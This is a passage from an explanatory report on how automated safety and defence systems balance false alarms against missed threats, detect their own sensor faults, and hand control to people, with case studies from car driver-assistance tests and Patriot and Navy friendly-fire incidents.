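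false stops × C_false < real emergencies × C_miss

so the limit is C_miss / C_false false stops for each real emergency. With the invented costs for an open motorway, that is 100 / 2 = 50. With a lorry always close behind, it is 100 / 25 = 4.

The car with a damaged radar in the earlier fail-safe example braked needlessly about 30 times for every real emergency. On an open road it would still be better to leave the system on, even though nearly all its responses would be wrong. If a lorry is close behind one-tenth of the time, the average harm from a false stop is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 25 = 4.3. The limit then falls to about 23 false stops per real emergency, which is below the car's rate, so switching off is better. The rarity of real threats is central to the fail-safe argument, but it can't determine whether to switch the system off without an estimate of the harm from each kind of error.

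### Why the cases give no error rates

The Stark and Tempe cases show that holding a defence back for fear of false alarms can leave people unprotected when the human backup fails. They don't show how often this happens, because investigators studied them after people had died. Nobody counted the harmless aircraft that the Stark's gun might have fired on in automatic mode, and nobody published a count of how often Uber's delay stopped its cars from braking for obstacles that weren't there.

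Developers can measure false alarms by running the system with its actions blocked, recording when it would have acted, and checking the recordings. Suppose a car needs emergency braking once in 3,000 hours of driving, as in the earlier example, and 50 false stops per real emergency are tolerable, which allows one false stop every 60 hours. If false stops occur independently at a steady rate, 180 hours without one is enough to show with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below that limit.

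Those 180 hours would probably not include a real emergency, so they would provide almost no evidence about missed threats. Developers who adjust a system based only on ordinary driving will see many false alarms and hardly any misses, which encourages them to make it too reluctant to act. To measure misses, they have to stage threats, as Thatcham did with its dummy, and repeat the tests with sensors disconnected or giving false readings.

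## Can the system tell that it is blind?

A defence can switch off, reorganise its working parts or hand the decision to a person only after something has detected the fault. If the fault goes undetected, a fail-safe design keeps acting on bad data, a fail-operational design keeps using the broken part, and a crew keeps trusting the display.

A blind sensor is hard to detect because it can produce the same data as a working sensor facing an empty scene. When a radar detects nothing ahead, the road may be clear or mud may be covering the sensor. Every check compares the sensor's output with what a healthy sensor should produce, so it misses any fault that produces normal-looking output.

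### Five kinds of check

| Check | How it works | Detects well | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test | The system sends a known signal through its own circuits, or writes a pattern to memory and reads it back | Dead components, broken wires, low voltage | Dirt outside the sensor, a bent bracket, faults that come and go |
| Signal quality | Software measures noise, echo strength or image sharpness | Dirt, fog, water on a lens | Strong, clear data that are wrong |
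| Comparison | Two sensors measure the same object | A sensor that fails or drifts a long way | Small drifts, errors that both sensors share |
| Plausibility | Software tests readings against physics, a map or earlier readings | Sudden jumps, impossible speeds | Slow drifts, constant errors |
| Learned monitor | A trained program flags data unlike its training examples | Unfamiliar scenes, some kinds of damage | Wrong data that look normal |

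Suppose a minor collision turns a car's front radar 2 degrees to one side. The radar's circuits still work and its echoes are as strong as before, so it passes the first two checks. But it places an object 100 m away about 3.5 m (100 × tan 2°) to one side, roughly the width of a lane. Comparing the radar's readings with the camera's could reveal the error.

Comparing sensors has limits too, because healthy sensors also disagree. If a radar's distance errors are typically 0.5 m and a camera's are 3 m, the difference between their readings is typically √(0.5² + 3²), or about 3 m. To avoid constant false alarms, the system might flag only differences above 9 m, so a radar that has drifted by 5 m would usually go undetected. A large difference also doesn't identify which sensor is wrong.

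A self-test can miss an intermittent fault because the fault may be absent when the test runs. If a fault is present 10% of the time, a single test misses it nine times out of ten. Ten tests at unrelated times have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching it at least once, provided that the system records any failure and doesn't clear it when other tests pass.

None of these checks covers the response itself. A tank's radar can be tested on passing birds all day, but the crew can't fire an interceptor every morning to see whether the launcher works. The badly connected wire in the USS Stark's gun was a fault in the response equipment.

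### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers measure how well a system detects its own faults by its diagnostic coverage. In IEC 61508, this is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic checks detect:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 use 60%, 90% and 99% as the marks for low, medium and high coverage.

Suppose a radar has 20 dangerous failures per million hours of use. With 90% coverage, two of them go undetected. If a workshop inspects the radar every 2,000 hours and always finds hidden faults, each one lasts 1,000 hours on average. The radar is then blind without anyone knowing for 2 × 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%, of the time. Either raising the coverage to 99% or inspecting the radar ten times as often would cut this to 0.02%.

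A coverage figure is only as good as the list of failures behind it. Engineers usually list the ways each component can fail, then estimate or test how many the checks would catch, so a failure missing from the list doesn't lower the figure. The figure also leaves out situations in which every component works as designed but the sensor still can't see. A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses those situations.

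Darkness is one such situation. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a camera and a long-range radar of the kinds that carmakers use. They followed the 2026 protocol of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. At night the camera detected the target car clearly less often and made larger errors in distance and speed. The radar's performance hardly changed. In most of the tests with crossing traffic, neither sensor detected the other car early enough to be useful, because both pointed mainly ahead. Neither sensor was faulty in any of these tests, so a self-test would presumably have passed both. The study covered only one model of each sensor, but the physics applies widely, because a camera depends on outside light and a radar emits its own signal.

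### Sap, scratches and badly repaired bumpers

In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, published by NHTSA in December 2025, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues tested what happens to car sensors as they age. They focused on damage that builds up over years or that an owner may never see, such as scratches, tree sap, and grime or repair filler in front of a radar. They left out complete sensor failures, which are easy to detect and carmakers already handle.

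The researchers imitated this damage with prepared samples. They used plastic that they had sandblasted, tinted, or coated with sealant or shellac for the cameras and lidars, and panels carrying spruce needles, blacktop, epoxy or body filler for the radars. Each kind of damage had three levels of severity. After tests with stationary targets, they mounted two cameras, five radars and four lidars on a car and drove it behind a target car. Both cars weaved from side to side and varied the distance between them. Precise satellite positioning recorded the target's true position.

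Shellac prevented one camera from detecting the target in nine of twelve runs, while most of the other coatings didn't reduce that camera's maximum range. Coverings on the radars weakened the echoes more than they shifted the measured positions. Echo strength may therefore be a better sign of radar trouble than a comparison of positions.

Some damaged sensors appeared to improve. One radar's average position error fell as the body filler in front of it got thicker. Stowe and colleagues suggest that such coverings filter out weak signals and leave only the strongest echoes from the target. A monitor that measured only the scatter in the data would have rated this radar healthier than before, although filler generally reduced the radars' range.

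These results probably overstate how well some of the sensors work. The track was nearly empty. For sensors that produce raw points rather than finished objects, the researchers also used the target's known position to pick out the right points, information a car on the road doesn't have.

The researchers then tested three production cars, each with a front radar and a camera. They covered the radar, left the camera clear, and drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a soft dummy car.

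| Car | Emergency braking with the radar covered | Fault warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | Failed with 6 of the 14 coverings tested | After about 15 minutes of repeated tests |
| Vehicle 2 | Worked with all 15 coverings | None |
| Vehicle 3 | Worked with all 15 coverings | During the tests |

When Vehicle 1 failed, it gave no collision warning and did not brake. To test whether it would detect the blockage, the researchers covered its radar with the heaviest layer of steel-reinforced epoxy and repeated the approach about three times. After roughly 15 minutes, the dashboard showed a fault and the car switched off its radar functions. These functions returned to normal after the researchers removed the covering and restarted the car. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 12.5 km in that time before the fault appeared. The nearly empty track may have slowed detection, because even an uncovered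 radar would have had few objects to detect there.

Vehicle 1's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, still worked with the coverings that had disabled its emergency braking. Detecting a moving car over a long period is easier than detecting a stationary one in time to stop, so working cruise control doesn't guarantee working emergency braking. A driver would still reasonably take working cruise control as evidence that the radar was fine.

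Vehicle 2's silence is harder to interpret. Its radar may have worked through every covering, or its camera may have made up for a blocked radar. In the second case, the driver would have lost a backup without knowing it, and might discover this only at night, when the camera is weaker. A system that combines sensors therefore needs to check each one separately as well as the combined result.

In the lane-keeping tests, Vehicle 1 failed to detect the dashed line on its left about 60% of the time, even with a clean camera. A monitor that counted missed lines could therefore hardly distinguish a dirty lens from the car's ordinary performance. The researchers made only one run per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little.

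Several manufacturers told the researchers that they disable a driver-assistance feature when a health check finds degraded performance, because the driver remains responsible for the car. This is the fail-safe approach, but Vehicle 1 was already unable to brake for the dummy when its warning appeared. NHTSA's proposed procedures for verifying that a car detects malfunctions would be more useful if they limited how long detection may take.

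Finding the fault doesn't restore the sensor's view. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* reviews remedies such as recalibrating sensors and cleaning up blurred images, but notes that none of them works when a sensor fails completely. It therefore goes on to discuss redundancy.

### Monitors that learn what normal data look like

A neural network that classifies images has to choose among the labels it has learned, even when the image shows none of them. It typically gives each label a score and converts the scores into percentages by this rule:

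share of label i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

If a smeared image scores 6 for "car", 2 for "bicycle" and 1 for "pedestrian", the network reports a car with about 98% confidence. The percentage measures only how far "car" scores above the other two labels, and all three may be wrong.

Researchers have therefore built separate monitors that estimate whether an image resembles the training data. One type compresses the image and tries to rebuild it, assuming it will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Another compares the network's internal summary of the image with summaries of the training images. A third estimates directly how probable the image is. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can respond. The car in *Connected Dependability Cage*, for example, switches to a perception program without AI.

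These monitors can mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them photographs of house numbers. The models rated the house numbers as more probable than the kind of photographs they had learned from, partly because smoother, simpler images tend to get high ratings. A smeared lens also makes images smoother, so a monitor of this type might miss it.

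False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 raises 108 false alarms an hour. Requiring ten flagged images in a row would remove many of them, but the monitor would then take a third of a second to react. That delay is tolerable for mud on a lens, but a tank has less than a second to stop a rocket.

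A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can also raise false alarms and miss real faults. A parade float may look like nothing in the training data and still be easy to avoid, while an image from a slightly misaligned camera looks normal. Simpler checks can catch some errors that a learned monitor would miss. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's computer changed its label for the pedestrian several times in a few seconds, and a plausibility check could have treated those changes as a sign that the label was unreliable.

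### The USS Gettysburg

On the USS Gettysburg, some of the crew knew about the fault but the people on duty did not. The cruiser was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, it fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters returning to the carrier. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed another jet.

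The ship's combat system had mislabelled the jets, but the captain gave the order to fire. In December 2025, the Navy released its 152-page investigation, with many passages blacked out.

The ship had been losing information for weeks. According to The War Zone, the investigators found that Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, was "noticeably degraded" and had dropped out repeatedly. Air Force Times reports that on the night of the incident it was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Universal Time. The investigators also listed a problem with the messages that aircraft send over the link to report their own position and identity.

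The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had several intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed old replies, failed to display replies in the current military mode, or didn't match its data with the network that combines the radar tracks of several ships. A self-test that only checked whether the equipment was switched on and receiving could have missed all of these faults. Checking the age of each reply might have caught the old ones.

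Two other sensors were weaker than usual. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the missiles were fired. An early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

Several sailors told investigators about the frequent IFF problems, but nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators didn't know about the malfunction. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the ship identified them as anti-ship missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had launched earlier that night.

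Air Force Times puts the two launches at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Zulu, which is 2:25 to 2:26 a.m. in the Red Sea, but The War Zone reports that the first jet's crew watched the missile approach shortly before 2 a.m. local time. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the strike group's battle watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The second jet's crew estimated that the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as 100 feet.

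The investigators mostly blamed the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* and Task & Purpose both quote the finding that his decision to shoot was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators judged it against all the information available to the ship, some of which indicated that the aircraft were friendly. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting, and that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

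The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. Training was a problem, since the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the summary mentions neither the IFF nor the data link, whose faults the operators needed to know about that night. Because so much of the investigation is redacted, outsiders can't judge how much each cause contributed.

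The IFF problem affected more than one ship. A Navy official told reporters that it existed "across the board" and that the Navy had worked with industry to correct the software. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on fixing deficiencies in the Aegis combat system, which the Gettysburg and many other American warships use. The official said the repairs were still under way.

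### What a missing reply means

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why it mattered that the watch didn't know about the IFF fault. Suppose one contact in ten is hostile and hostile aircraft never reply to IFF. Let f be the share of friendly aircraft whose replies fail to appear. Then the probability that a contact without a reply is hostile is

P(hostile | no reply) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × f)

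With healthy equipment, the system might get no reply from 2% of friendly aircraft (f = 2%). Out of 1,000 contacts, that leaves 18 friendly aircraft and 100 hostile ones that give no reply, so the probability that any one of them is hostile is 0.1 / 0.118, or 85%. If a fault raises f to 30%, the number of friendly aircraft in this group rises to 270, and the probability falls to 0.1 / 0.37, or 27%.

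These figures are invented, but they show that operators can reason correctly from the screen and still be badly wrong. With the illustrative values used earlier for a warship in peacetime, the crew should fire only if the probability that the contact is hostile is above 75%. An operator who assumes the equipment is working would put that probability at 85% and fire, while one who knows of the fault would put it at 27% and hold fire. For a ship under attack, the earlier threshold was 25%, so both would fire, but the second operator's estimate is so close to the threshold that any further sign of a friendly aircraft should change the decision.

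Even a suspicion that the IFF is faulty is useful. If the crew thinks there is a one in five chance of a fault, the average value of f is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%, and the probability that the contact is hostile falls from 85% to 59%, which would be enough to stop the shot in peacetime.

Repeating an identification request helps only if the second attempt can succeed where the first failed. If replies failed at random 2% of the time, two missing replies in a row would be strong evidence of an enemy, but if a persistent fault is blocking replies, a second missing reply adds no further evidence.

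A missing reply doesn't show which end has failed. After a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait involving three F-15s, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asked whether the jets had failed to reply or whether a crew or its software had failed to recognise the replies, but did not answer the question. If each jet had an independent 2% chance of failing to reply, all three would fail about eight times in a million. So when several aircraft fail to reply at once, a shared fault or a fault at the receiver is much more likely than separate failures on each jet.

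A ship can also measure f directly, using aircraft whose identity it already knows. If six of 20 known friendly aircraft show no reply, the estimate is 30%. The combat system could update this estimate continuously and display it beside every unknown contact. A running estimate would have been more useful to the Gettysburg's new watch than a test result from the start of the day.

### The clock error at Dhahran

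A system can also be blind while its sensors are working. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery that should have defended the area never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (US General Accounting Office, 1992) traced the failure to the way the software calculated time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, much as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, which made each tenth too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

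100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

A Scud flying at about 1,700 m/s covers nearly 580 m in that time, and the auditors put the resulting shift at 687 m. After first detecting an object, the radar searched for it again inside a small zone where the software predicted it would be. Because the zone was now in the wrong place, the software found nothing there and dropped the real missile as a false detection.

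If every calculation had used the same slightly low value for one tenth, the errors would mostly have cancelled out. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software, so the system was comparing two times with different errors.

The prediction zone was a plausibility check, meant to keep the system from tracking false echoes. Once the clock was wrong, the check rejected good data. A self-test of the radar would have found no fault, because the radar had detected the missile. Comparing the calculated time with a second clock would have revealed the error long before it reached a third of a second.

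People had noticed the problem, but the crew didn't get the information in a form they could use. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli users had reported that the zone shifted after eight hours of continuous running. On 21 February the Patriot project office warned units about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

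### False terrain warnings

Like the Air Force's Auto GCAS, the terrain warning system on airliners relies on a stored map, but it only alerts the pilots to climb and does not take control. When satellite navigation gives a false position, the system may warn of a mountain while the aircraft is over the sea. The satellite receiver can pass its self-test and report a strong signal throughout.

Such corruption has become common near conflict zones. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that it affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by that August. The International Air Transport Association said in its February 2025 safety report that reported cases rose by 500% between 2023 and 2024. These figures cover corrupted positions of all kinds, only some of which led to a terrain warning. Reports may also have increased partly because crews learned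 to recognise the problem.

OPSGROUP warned in a 2024 report that crews were getting used to ignoring terrain warnings. Bayes' rule shows why that is tempting. Suppose a crew gets a real warning once in 10,000 flights and a false one once in 50,000. Then 83% of warnings are real. If corrupted navigation raises the rate of false warnings to one flight in 20, only about one warning in 500 is real.

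Ignoring all the warnings would still be a mistake. If hitting the ground is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, then under the decision rule from the previous section, a pilot should climb whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 0.01%. The chance here is one in 500, or 0.2%. But pilots who have had dozens of false warnings may hesitate, and a real one leaves only seconds to react.

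Pilots can use height to check whether a terrain warning is plausible. If the pressure altimeter shows 11,000 m, the pilot can safely dismiss the warning, because no mountain is that high. Near an airport among hills, the pilot can't rule out a warning this way. Many aircraft let the crew switch off the map-based warnings and keep the older ones, which use a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground. This removes most of the false warnings but also the early ones, because the radio altimeter only detects the ground below the aircraft. The crew also has to remember to switch the map back on once the position is reliable again.

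## Can a person take over in time?

A pilot who hears a terrain warning is already flying the aircraft. Someone who has only been supervising an automatic system has to notice that they need to step in, understand the situation and decide what to do before they can act. Researchers have mostly timed this in driving simulators, where the car drives itself until it reaches a limit and then signals the driver to take over.

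### From the request to the first action

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on such takeovers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count a turn of the steering wheel of more than 2 degrees, or a press of the brake pedal of more than 10% of its travel, as that input. Takeover time therefore includes the time the driver needs to notice, understand and decide, but only the start of the driver's action.

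In a meta-analysis that Liang and colleagues summarise, drivers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, based on 520 cases from the literature. The averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers usually take longer if they were busy with something else, especially a mentally demanding task, and respond faster when the danger is urgent.

| Case from the first section | Time available | Result of an average takeover |
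|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired at a tank from 200 m | 0.8 s | About 1.9 s too late |
| Car at 50 km/h, obstacle 30 m ahead, dry road | 1.3 s | About 1.4 s too late |
| The same car on a wet road | Just under 0.8 s | About 2 s too late |
| Sea-skimming missile within the ship's radar horizon | 92 s | About 89 s left |

The comparison is rough. The car figures apply to a driver who has handed over the driving. A driver who is already steering and watching the road may brake sooner. A ship's crew has to identify the missile and coordinate a response, which takes much longer than pressing a pedal. The crew of the USS Stark had about two minutes after the first missile launch and did not fire.

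Takeover times in real cars may also differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. That would be just quick enough for the car on the dry road, but too slow for the wet road or the tank. The manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road more closely than the people in many simulator studies.

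Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Suppose, for illustration, that half of drivers respond within 2.3 seconds and that the times follow a lognormal curve, a common model for skewed data, with an average of 2.7 seconds. One driver in 20 would then need about 6 seconds or more. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 m in 2.7 seconds and 217 m in 6 seconds, and it needs another 82 m to stop on a dry road. If the car detects a stationary obstacle 150 m ahead, even a driver with an average response time will take over too late to stop, so the car has to start braking by itself.

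Giving the driver more notice to take over helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that short notice leads drivers to overreact, while very long notice adds little safety and may make the request look like a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, but say this approach needs further study.

### Hands on the wheel before the picture is right

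The time drivers take to get physically ready, for example by putting their hands back on the wheel, varies little between situations. Liang and colleagues suggest that these movements are largely a reflex. Understanding the traffic takes conscious effort, so a driver can be holding the wheel and still not know which lane is free.

A fast first reaction is weak evidence that a driver is ready to take over. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that in more urgent scenarios, drivers reacted faster but handled the car more roughly and took longer to complete the whole takeover. The study attributes the rough handling to a lack of time to take in the surrounding traffic.

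Psychologists call the correct picture "situational awareness", which means perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A camera can record when a driver first moves the wheel, but researchers have to infer awareness. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) inferred it from questionnaires and eye movements, and measured reaction times separately, in nine combinations of traffic density and distracting task. The 2.72-second average doesn't show when drivers regained a correct picture, which may happen well after they touch the controls.

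All these times start with a request. After a silent fault there is no request, and the driver first has to discover that the system has missed something. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display could help. They put 48 drivers in a simulator with a partially automated car, which steers and brakes but relies on the driver to watch the road. Each driver saw one of four versions of a display projected onto the view ahead:

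- no added information
- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected
- a green line showing the path the car planned to take over the next 3 to 5 seconds
- both the boxes and the line

Each driver met six hazards. Three were visible, such as roadworks, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Some drivers met them by day and others at night. The car handled none of them and gave no warning. The only clues on the display were a missing box or a planned path that ran into the hazard.

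Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped drivers take over mainly by improving their situational awareness. The boxes improved awareness most, and the planned path increased trust most. This supports showing people what a system has detected, so that they can notice what it has missed. However, the evidence is limited because each of the eight combinations of display and lighting had only six drivers on average, and the drivers' average age was under 28. More trust is also not an advantage when the system is failing. The drivers had to notice that a box was absent, which is probably harder than noticing a warning.

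### The British Tornado

The best-documented military evidence comes from the American Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground battery that protects troops and bases rather than a single vehicle, but its record is relevant because its crews supervise the same steps of tracking, identifying and firing, and rely on the same kinds of sensors, links and IFF. They also had more time than a tank crew would have. In the first shootdown, the crew believed that a missile was about to hit their battery.

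Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it descended, its flight path matched a Patriot battery's computer criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol on the radar display showing such a missile coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) request and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

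The crew had followed the rules for self-defence. Several earlier failures made their decision look reasonable:

- **Classification:** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.
- **The aircraft's IFF:** The equipment had passed a check before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any request during the whole mission. The board considered a power failure the most likely cause. Some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit, so the aircrew didn't know that they needed to follow the procedure for a failed IFF.
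- **The battery's IFF:** It could send encrypted requests, known as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used.
- **The link:** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
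- **Training:** Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, and the crew had no good way to tell whether it was.

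The number of friendly aircraft nearby was one clue. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, summarises a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of the operation, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft at 4,000 to 1. Suppose that the radar track and missing reply were 1,000 times as likely with an enemy missile as with a friendly aircraft. At that ratio, the odds of an enemy missile would be 1,000 to 4,000, a probability of 20%, which is below even the 25% threshold used earlier for a warship under attack.

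### The US Navy F/A-18

The second shootdown resulted from an attempt to prevent another mistake. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries put their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before any shot. But the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, rather than semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise firing.

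On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it left standby. According to Hawley, the interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and locked on to a Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who had been bombing targets near Karbala, according to CBS News.

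US Central Command's official account was that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In Hawley's account, the operators saw a missile that didn't exist and may never have known that the jet was there. Both accounts have people believing a false missile track. Hawley studied the incidents for the Army and gives a specific technical cause, but the full investigations are classified, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

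Standby was a weak safeguard here because the same order that made the launchers ready also removed the last barrier to automatic fire. The director either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

Some counts include a third incident. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had targeted it. Patriot did not shoot down an aircraft in that incident.

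### What the 18% figure means

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

The 18% is the share of Patriot's eleven engagements that were against wrong targets, not the chance that a friendly aircraft would be shot down. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the long-run share of wrong targets could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

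After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says getting approval often takes too long against ballistic missiles, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but it could have left the troops below undefended if the attack had continued.

### How operators become monitors

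Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley describes how Patriot's operators moved from controlling the system to supervising it, a shift Bode and Watts also describe. This gave them more equipment to monitor, and people are bad at staying alert for hours when nothing unusual happens. Operators also lose track of the situation and get less practice at the skills they need in an emergency. When something goes wrong, they have to rebuild their picture of the airspace before they can judge the computer's decision.

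Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, point out that designers automate a task because they think the computer will do it better than a person, yet they expect a person to recognise when the computer is wrong. An operator can do this only with enough time, skill and information. Hawley therefore argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

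The Army had made that more likely. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but operator training never included this information. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army shortened training and used less experienced crews. Its board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills". A crew could therefore be very good at the routine but have little practice at deciding when to depart from it.

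Hawley's argument fits the evidence well, but it rests on documents, interviews and observation rather than a controlled comparison of crews. He had also warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so the shootdowns supported a position he already held. Still, he reports that similar mistakes continued in tests of later Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script, which makes it less likely that the 2003 shootdowns were just bad luck.

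He objects to using a nearly automatic mode, adapted from a system designed for nuclear war, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, but he does not oppose automation itself. Many ballistic missiles arriving together could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot, and he warns that crews can trust a system too little as well as too much.

Patriot soldiers rank the problems somewhat differently. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. A higher score means more harm:

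| Problem | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the situation | 5.1 |
| Focusing on one thing and missing others | 4.8 |
| Not knowing what the system is doing now or will do next | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying a track | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendation uncritically | 3.0 |
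| Managing system settings and fire control together | 2.8 |

Uncritical acceptance, which is central to Hawley's account, ranked near the bottom. The two views may be compatible, because an operator who doesn't understand how a system fails has little reason to question it. People may also be poor judges of their own overtrust. Drzymala and colleagues noticed that the technical specialists worried about overtrust more than other soldiers did, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

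### What an alert crew would still have lacked

McCarthy's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examines more than the crew's actions. It uses a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as a property of the whole system. The analyst asks which controls, at every level from the battery to the top headquarters, should have prevented the accident and why they didn't, rather than tracing failures back to a broken part or a human error.

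For the Tornado, this makes the main question why the battery was operating with one source of identification, rather than why the crew trusted the computer. The battery's headquarters knew that the data link was missing but let the battery operate alone because nearby troops needed protection. Headquarters could still have sent narrower classification criteria by voice for the crew to enter by hand. Air commanders had also set approach routes and heights without considering where the Patriot batteries were. If anyone had checked the Tornado's IFF replies during the mission, the aircrew could have learned of the fault before returning to Kuwait.

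The difference from Hawley matters for design because better training might have made the crew doubt the symbol on the screen, but it would not have given them a second source of information. McCarthy thinks the voice relay was too slow for them to check with headquarters in time.

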